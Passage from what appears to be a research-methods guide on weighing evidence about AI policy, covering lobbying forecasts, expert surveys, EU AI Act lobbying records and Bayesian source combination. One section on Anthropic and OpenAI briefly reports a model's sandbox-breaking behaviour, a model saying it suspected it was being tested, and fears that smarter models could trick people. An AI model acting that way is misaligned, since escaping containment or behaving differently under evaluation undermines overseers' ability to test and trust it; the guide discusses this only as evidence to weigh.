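Altman may have meant his warning. He was objecting to a draft under which officials might have classed OpenAI's models as high-risk, and the final Act put general-purpose models in a separate category with different duties. If companies' objections helped bring about that change, the warning may have prevented the event it described. A researcher who checks such a prediction therefore needs to record which draft it referred to and how the text changed afterwards.

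Meta did carry out a similar warning. In July 2024 it said it would not release its next models that could process both images and text in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation, and it then excluded European users from the licence for them. Meta controlled the outcome, so its warning was closer to an announcement of a plan than a forecast. The dispute also largely concerned data protection law, so it would be a mistake to count the case as an effect of the AI Act.

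Two companies can't show how often such warnings come true. A better test would start from old consultation responses, which show who wrote them and when. A researcher could take the 352 companies and business associations that answered the European Commission's 2020 consultation on AI, list those that predicted firms would leave or withhold products, and look up what each firm did. Many of the warnings would be too vague to check. For example, Zvi describes opponents of regulation in the US who claim that any rules at all would doom the country to lose its lead, and no single year's events could refute that.

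### Volunteers, vague events and distant dates

Most of the 421 people whom Epoch scored had found the survey through social media and a newsletter about AI. Half of them expected machines that could do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Their forecasts can't show what AI professionals in general expect. But self-selection is less of a problem for forecasts than for opinions, because scoring can show whether the volunteers were right. Those who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate on the 2025 questions as those who expected them later, so the scores don't settle which group is right about when the machines will arrive.

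A panel that researchers recruit is better, though its members can still drop out. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that asking the same people repeatedly may help to separate real changes of mind from noise. The Forecasting Research Institute did this by asking people to rate how much AI will matter by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 means "technology of the century". Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, experts' average forecast rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and superforecasters' rose from 7.50 to 7.89.

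Even specialists can write a vague question. The institute asked its panellists to forecast what share of them would say that each of three scenarios, with slow, moderate or rapid progress, best matched the world in 2030. It first described the answers as the probabilities of the scenarios, then corrected this after readers objected in the comments on its *Introducing LEAP*. A forecast share isn't the probability of a scenario, because someone could be certain that 30% of panellists will call progress rapid without giving rapid progress a 30% chance.

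The scenarios caused a second problem. The slow one included household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* puts the chance of that scenario's capabilities arriving by the end of 2030 at well under one in 1,000. "Slow" was the closest of the three scenarios for anyone who expected less, so choosing it didn't mean expecting the robots.

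A forecast can also become impossible to score after it is made. Epoch's survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could manipulate people, and the median forecast was 40%. In April 2025 OpenAI removed that category from its safety framework, so nobody could score the answers. Other predictions combine several events. The investor-published State of AI Report (2026) had predicted that President Trump would issue an order to ban state AI laws and that the Supreme Court would find it unconstitutional. Trump issued the order but the Court had not made such a ruling, and the report graded the prediction "partial". Two separate predictions would have given a clear hit and, so far, a clear miss.

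Forecasts about distant dates are the hardest to check. In the spring of 2026 the institute's median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that human-level AI existed, and 2050 as the median year if that happened. Together these answers imply only about a 40% chance by 2050, so "experts expect human-level AI by 2050" would be a misreading. Nobody will be able to score the forecast for decades, and scores on short-term questions are a poor substitute. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of the risk to humanity by 2100.

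Discussion doesn't settle such questions either. For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The worried group put the chance at 20% and the sceptical group at 0.12%, and neither moved much towards the other. They also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most. Officials can look for similar questions in interviews. If a stakeholder says AI will probably be uncontrollable by 2050, an official can't check that, but can ask what the stakeholder would expect to see by the end of 2028 if it were true, and how likely they think that is.

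## Checking the findings against documents

Officials can often check testimony about the past straight away against documents written at the time, whereas they have to wait to learn whether a forecast was right. For example, a lobbyist may tell an interviewer that a company never asked for a weaker rule, when the ministry still has the company's letter asking for one.

The writer of a document has aims, as an interviewee does, so a researcher has to be equally careful with both. It helps to ask who wrote the document, when, for whom, and what the writer had reason to leave out.

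| Document | Who writes it, and for whom | When | What it tends to leave out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lobbying register entry | The lobbying organisation, because the law requires it | At set intervals | What anyone said; contacts the law doesn't cover |
| Meeting record | Usually an official, for colleagues | Within days | Whatever seemed minor or embarrassing; passages officials black out before release |
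| Successive drafts of a law | Officials or legislators, for one another | As the text changes | Who asked for a change, and why |
| Company filing | The company and its lawyers, for investors and regulators | Before a share sale, then regularly | Which of the many listed risks worry the company most |
| Safety framework or model report | Company staff, for customers, governments and the public | Often at a model's release | Many unreleased models; disagreement among staff |
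| Court exhibit | Often an employee, for colleagues | At the time, though outsiders may see it years later | Whatever neither side's lawyers chose to use |

A lobby register is a good document to check first because it shows how organisations are connected. One company's entry in Germany's Bundestag lobby register lists twelve memberships, including the trade association Bitkom and business groups linked to three political parties. Readers of consultation responses can use that list to spot when the company and its associations make the same request.

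Court exhibits are valuable because the people who wrote them rarely expected outsiders to read them. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) quotes a court document in which Google said it had been "successful in slowing down and delaying" proposed EU rules on online privacy. A company is unlikely to say this in a consultation response. But employees sometimes exaggerate their successes to their bosses, and one quotation can't show how much of the delay Google caused.

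A company may describe the same danger differently in different documents. Lawyers drafting a share prospectus tend to list every risk they can think of, because investors can sue if the company conceals one. In a model report, the company has to persuade customers that the product is safe enough to use. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic were both trying to convince investors that their businesses were sound while assuring governments that their models didn't pose unacceptable risks.

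Meeting records can be hard to get. *How is Big Tech influencing AI regulation* (Vidal, 2025) describes how Vidal and a colleague spent more than a year asking seven European governments for records of their meetings with large technology companies about AI. One British ministry released documents without the names of the officials who attended, and another said that answering would cost too much. Spain's economy ministry refused to release minutes, saying they were internal notes. Denmark's digital ministry confirmed that meetings had taken place but said that nobody had taken minutes.

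Vidal found that meetings between companies and EU institutions are easier to trace than meetings with national governments. A researcher who counts recorded meetings will therefore find more lobbying in Brussels than in Copenhagen, even if companies are equally active in both.

### OpenAI's paper on the AI Act

In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. A month later, Perrigo (2023) revealed a seven-page paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials in September 2022, in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. TIME had obtained the paper from the European Commission under freedom of information rules.

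The draft AI Act placed strict duties on "high-risk" systems, including transparency and human oversight. In its paper, OpenAI argued that GPT-3, a forerunner of the model behind ChatGPT, was not high-risk by itself, although people could use it for high-risk purposes. It opposed an amendment that would have made a system high-risk if its text or images could pass for authentic human work, saying that the Act's rules on labelling AI content would be enough. It also wanted exceptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions or writing exam questions for a person to check.

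The paper contradicts Altman's testimony less than the headline suggests. OpenAI wrote it before releasing ChatGPT, about a weaker model and a foreign law. Someone could consistently want licences for the most powerful systems and no blanket high-risk label for GPT-3. But the paper shows that OpenAI had opposed a specific strict rule eight months before Altman called for regulation in Congress, which people who heard only his speeches wouldn't have known.

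OpenAI told TIME that it had sent the paper at policymakers' request and had commented on the draft as it stood at the time. An email from an official asking for the paper would confirm the request.

The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment. A campaigner who read the paper for TIME concluded, "They got what they asked for." But Google and Microsoft had also lobbied against strict duties for makers of general-purpose systems, so the omission doesn't show what effect OpenAI's paper had.

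Perrigo also used an interview to fill a gap in the record. According to the Commission's notes of a June 2022 meeting, three OpenAI employees were worried that general-purpose systems would count as high-risk. A Commission official, speaking anonymously, added that the employees never said what good regulation would look like, an omission of the kind that minutes rarely record. The notes and the official both gave the Commission's side of the meeting, but OpenAI's own paper, written three months later, confirmed that the company had this worry.

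### Matching lobbying papers to a draft law

In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU law on data protection and AI. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compared it with lobbying papers, some from the German lobby register. Some requests closely match the proposals. For example, the trade association DigitalEurope wanted coded data to stop counting as personal data when the recipient couldn't reasonably identify anyone, and the Commission proposed much the same.

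Other requests and proposals differ more than the campaign groups' summary implies:

| Request | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|
| Meta: pause the AI Act's implementation and enforcement | Postpone part of the Act by almost a year and a half |
| DigitalEurope: abolish the registration of AI systems | Drop it for systems that providers themselves judge not to be high-risk |
| Google: let companies refuse requests for personal data that take disproportionate effort | Let them refuse when the person is abusing the right to ask |
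| CCIA: raise the computing threshold above which a model counts as a systemic risk | No such change |

The example of CCIA's unsuccessful request comes from Markeviciute's report of CCIA's reaction. The campaign groups set out to trace companies' influence, so they concentrated on requests that succeeded. A fair test would list every request and record what happened to it.

Some matches between a company's requests and the final law can be accidental. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech’s last-minute blitz is further diluting the AI Act* reports that Meta sent 134 pages of detailed changes during the lobbying over the original Act. If those pages held 200 requests, and legislators would have made a tenth of the changes anyway, 20 requests would match the final law without any influence from Meta.

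According to Markeviciute, the Commission blamed the delay on slow implementation by member states and companies' need for time to adapt. Dated internal notes could help to test this explanation. The case for lobbying influence would be weaker if officials had planned the delay before the lobbying papers arrived, and stronger if their notes cited the papers. The AI part of the package took effect in July 2026 after further negotiation, and Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls the postponement of the high-risk duties its most consequential change. A researcher should now compare the lobbying papers with the final text.

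### What the Commission's files showed about its consulting

In February 2025 the Commission proposed another omnibus, which would cut companies' duties to report on sustainability and to check their suppliers for abuses. It skipped the usual impact assessment, arguing that Europe's competitiveness was a matter of critical urgency, and held no full public consultation. It said it had consulted in other ways: a call for evidence in late 2023, events with stakeholders in 2024, unsolicited submissions from organisations, and a two-day "reality check" and workshop with selected stakeholders shortly before the proposal.

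That list may make the Commission's consultation look broader than it was. Eight campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions and can inspect their files. According to the Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission’s compliance with ‘Better Regulation’ rules* (2025), the earlier activities covered simplification and reporting duties in general terms, so people with concerns about these particular proposals may not have known to raise them. Most of those invited to the February meetings represented industry, and the Commission couldn't explain how it had chosen them.

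The Commission produced only one record of its decision to skip the impact assessment, an email in which a senior official gave no reason. For three other urgent proposals, two on migrant smuggling and one on farm policy, it produced no written record of the decision. The Commission also gave its departments less than 24 hours, over a weekend, to comment on the sustainability proposal, although its fast-track procedure allows 48.

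The Ombudsman had seen files that the public hadn't, and she had no stake in sustainability law, so her account deserves more weight than the complainants' or the Commission's. But it covers only procedure. She declined to judge the evidence behind the proposals, and nothing in her findings shows that wider consultation would have changed the proposals. The three cases reached her through complaints, so they aren't evidence of how often the Commission prepares laws this way.

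The Commission replied that it had objective reasons to act urgently, but it agreed to record and publish its reasons in future. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on the European Commission's compliance with its 'Better Regulation' rules* (2026) closed the cases in June and compared two of the Commission's own documents. In February 2026 the Commission had promised that the papers replacing impact assessments would summarise what stakeholders said, but that item was missing from the list in the plans it published in April.

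These findings don't apply directly to the AI rules, for which the Commission consulted more. A Council of the EU document lists three public consultations for the Digital Omnibus, including one on AI, along with a call for evidence and more "reality checks". A researcher could still ask who attended those checks and who chose the attendees. According to the Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital and AI Omnibus*, there was no time for a proper impact assessment of the AI part by the end of the negotiations.

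### What AI company staff told Axios

In November 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released, citing more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates. That month, Anthropic rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behaviour from its new Claude Mythos 5.2 as low, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026). Together, the two reports make it look as though Anthropic's staff were contradicting their employer.

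But the two reports concern different models. Mills's sources were describing unnamed, unreleased models far more powerful than the public ones, while Anthropic was rating a model it had decided to release. An Anthropic engineer could agree with the rating and still think a stronger model in the lab was too dangerous to release.

According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic also published a risk report in August that covered Model 2, a system that staff used heavily and the company had no plans to release. Mills's sources may have meant Model 2 or, since three months had passed, something newer. The lack of a planned release doesn't show that Anthropic thought Model 2 unsafe, because the company said it routinely trains exploratory versions that it doesn't intend to release.

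Mills's report is good evidence that both companies were debating whether to release their strongest models. Two dozen people described the debate, and neither company denied it in the replies she quotes. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe".

Her report is much weaker evidence of how many employees had doubts. "Many" could be 50 people or 2,000, and some of her sources worked outside the companies. A source familiar with a debate may be describing colleagues' views, and worried employees have more reason than contented ones to call a journalist. The report also can't establish that the doubts are justified. One researcher told Mills that models "actually smarter than us" would be able to trick people, but that is a forecast, and Mills writes that the internal models haven't yet reached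 that point.

Anthropic's rating is evidence of what its tests found and of what the company was prepared to say publicly about one model. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and it had reasons to reassure customers even before that. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that in August the company said its most capable models wouldn't require a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. But Anthropic also disclosed a finding that a company trying only to reassure people would have left out. Mythos 5.2 said more often than other recent Claude models that it suspected it was being tested, which makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

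Several records could settle what the two reports leave open. A dated list of internal models, showing which ones the risk reports covered, would establish whether the staff and the company were discussing the same system. An anonymous survey of all technical staff about a named model, published with its response rate, would replace "many" with a number. The best evidence on whether models were hard to contain would be the logs of the containment tests, preferably examined by an outside body, as METR examined Anthropic's evidence on the pace of its research. The companies control all these records. Until they release them, journalists can ask each source which model they mean and what they personally saw it do.

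### Combining sources

Bayes' rule shows how much a new piece of evidence should change a researcher's mind:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds that a claim is true before considering the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing that evidence if the claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. For the lobbyist who predicted a delay 95% of the time when a rule would cause one and 70% of the time when it wouldn't, the ratio was only about 1.4 (95/70).

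Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that a company did or didn't skip a safety test. An informant would report a skipped test 60% of the time if the company had skipped it and 20% of the time if it hadn't, so one such report makes the odds 3 to 1 that the company skipped it. If three such informants independently conclude that the company skipped the test, the odds are 27 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3). If all three are repeating one briefing, they count as a single informant and the odds are still 3 to 1.

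| Evidence that the company skipped the test | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| Three informants repeating one briefing | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| The same three, plus an independent document with a ratio of 3 | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Three independent informants | 27 to 1 | 96% |

The researcher usually doesn't know whether the informants are independent, and even a small chance that they aren't weakens the evidence considerably. With a 10% chance that all three are repeating one briefing, the odds fall from 27 to 1 to about 9 to 1. If the company did run the test, three independent informants would all be wrong only 0.8% of the time, but a shared briefing would mislead all three 20% of the time. So if all three are wrong, they were probably repeating the same briefing.

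This mistake gets worse as the number of sources grows. If a researcher started at even odds, gave each of 24 sources a likelihood ratio of only 1.5, and treated them as independent, the odds would rise to about 17,000 to 1. If the 24 sources were really three circles of colleagues, each passing on one account, the odds would be about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%.

An interviewer can check whether informants' accounts are independent by asking each one how they know, who told them and when. Identical wording suggests a shared source, and an identical mistake suggests it more strongly. Two Fortune articles gave the same wrong number of interviews for the "95%" report on AI, so they weren't independent confirmations of it. Documents can share a source too. A press release, a safety report and an executive's interview may all come from one set of talking points.

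The ratios also have to concern the same claim. Multiplying the ratio for Mills's sources by the ratio for Anthropic's risk rating would be invalid, because the first concerns staff opinion of unreleased models and the second concerns the company's tests of a released one.

The rule also applies to missing evidence. Suppose the minutes of a meeting don't mention any request to weaken a regulation. If the official taking notes would have left out such a request 40% of the time, its absence from the minutes has a ratio of 0.4, and a 50% chance that the company made the request falls to 29%. In Denmark, where nobody took minutes, the lack of a written record has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the estimate.

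### What nobody writes down

Documents can't replace interviews, because people write them to create an impression and much of politics is never written down. Suppose a ministry drops a registration duty and a company then announces a data centre in the minister's region. The drafts would show the deletion and the press release would show the investment, but if the two were part of a deal, perhaps only the people who made it could reveal that. Officials who expect journalists to request their minutes may also write shorter ones.

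The Ombudsman's staff could find no written decision to skip the impact assessment for the farm proposal, so they had to ask the Commission. It said its political leaders had themselves requested the proposal, urgently and without an assessment. That may well be true, but it is testimony from an interested party, given after the complaint.

Researchers can learn more from documents and interviews by reading the documents first and then interviewing people about the gaps. For example, the Commission's record of a meeting with OpenAI in March 2023 describes a demonstration of ChatGPT's safety features. Someone who was there could say whether the company also raised its objections to the high-risk label. The interviewer should ask for that person's own account before showing them the record, because people tend to adjust their memories to match what they are shown.
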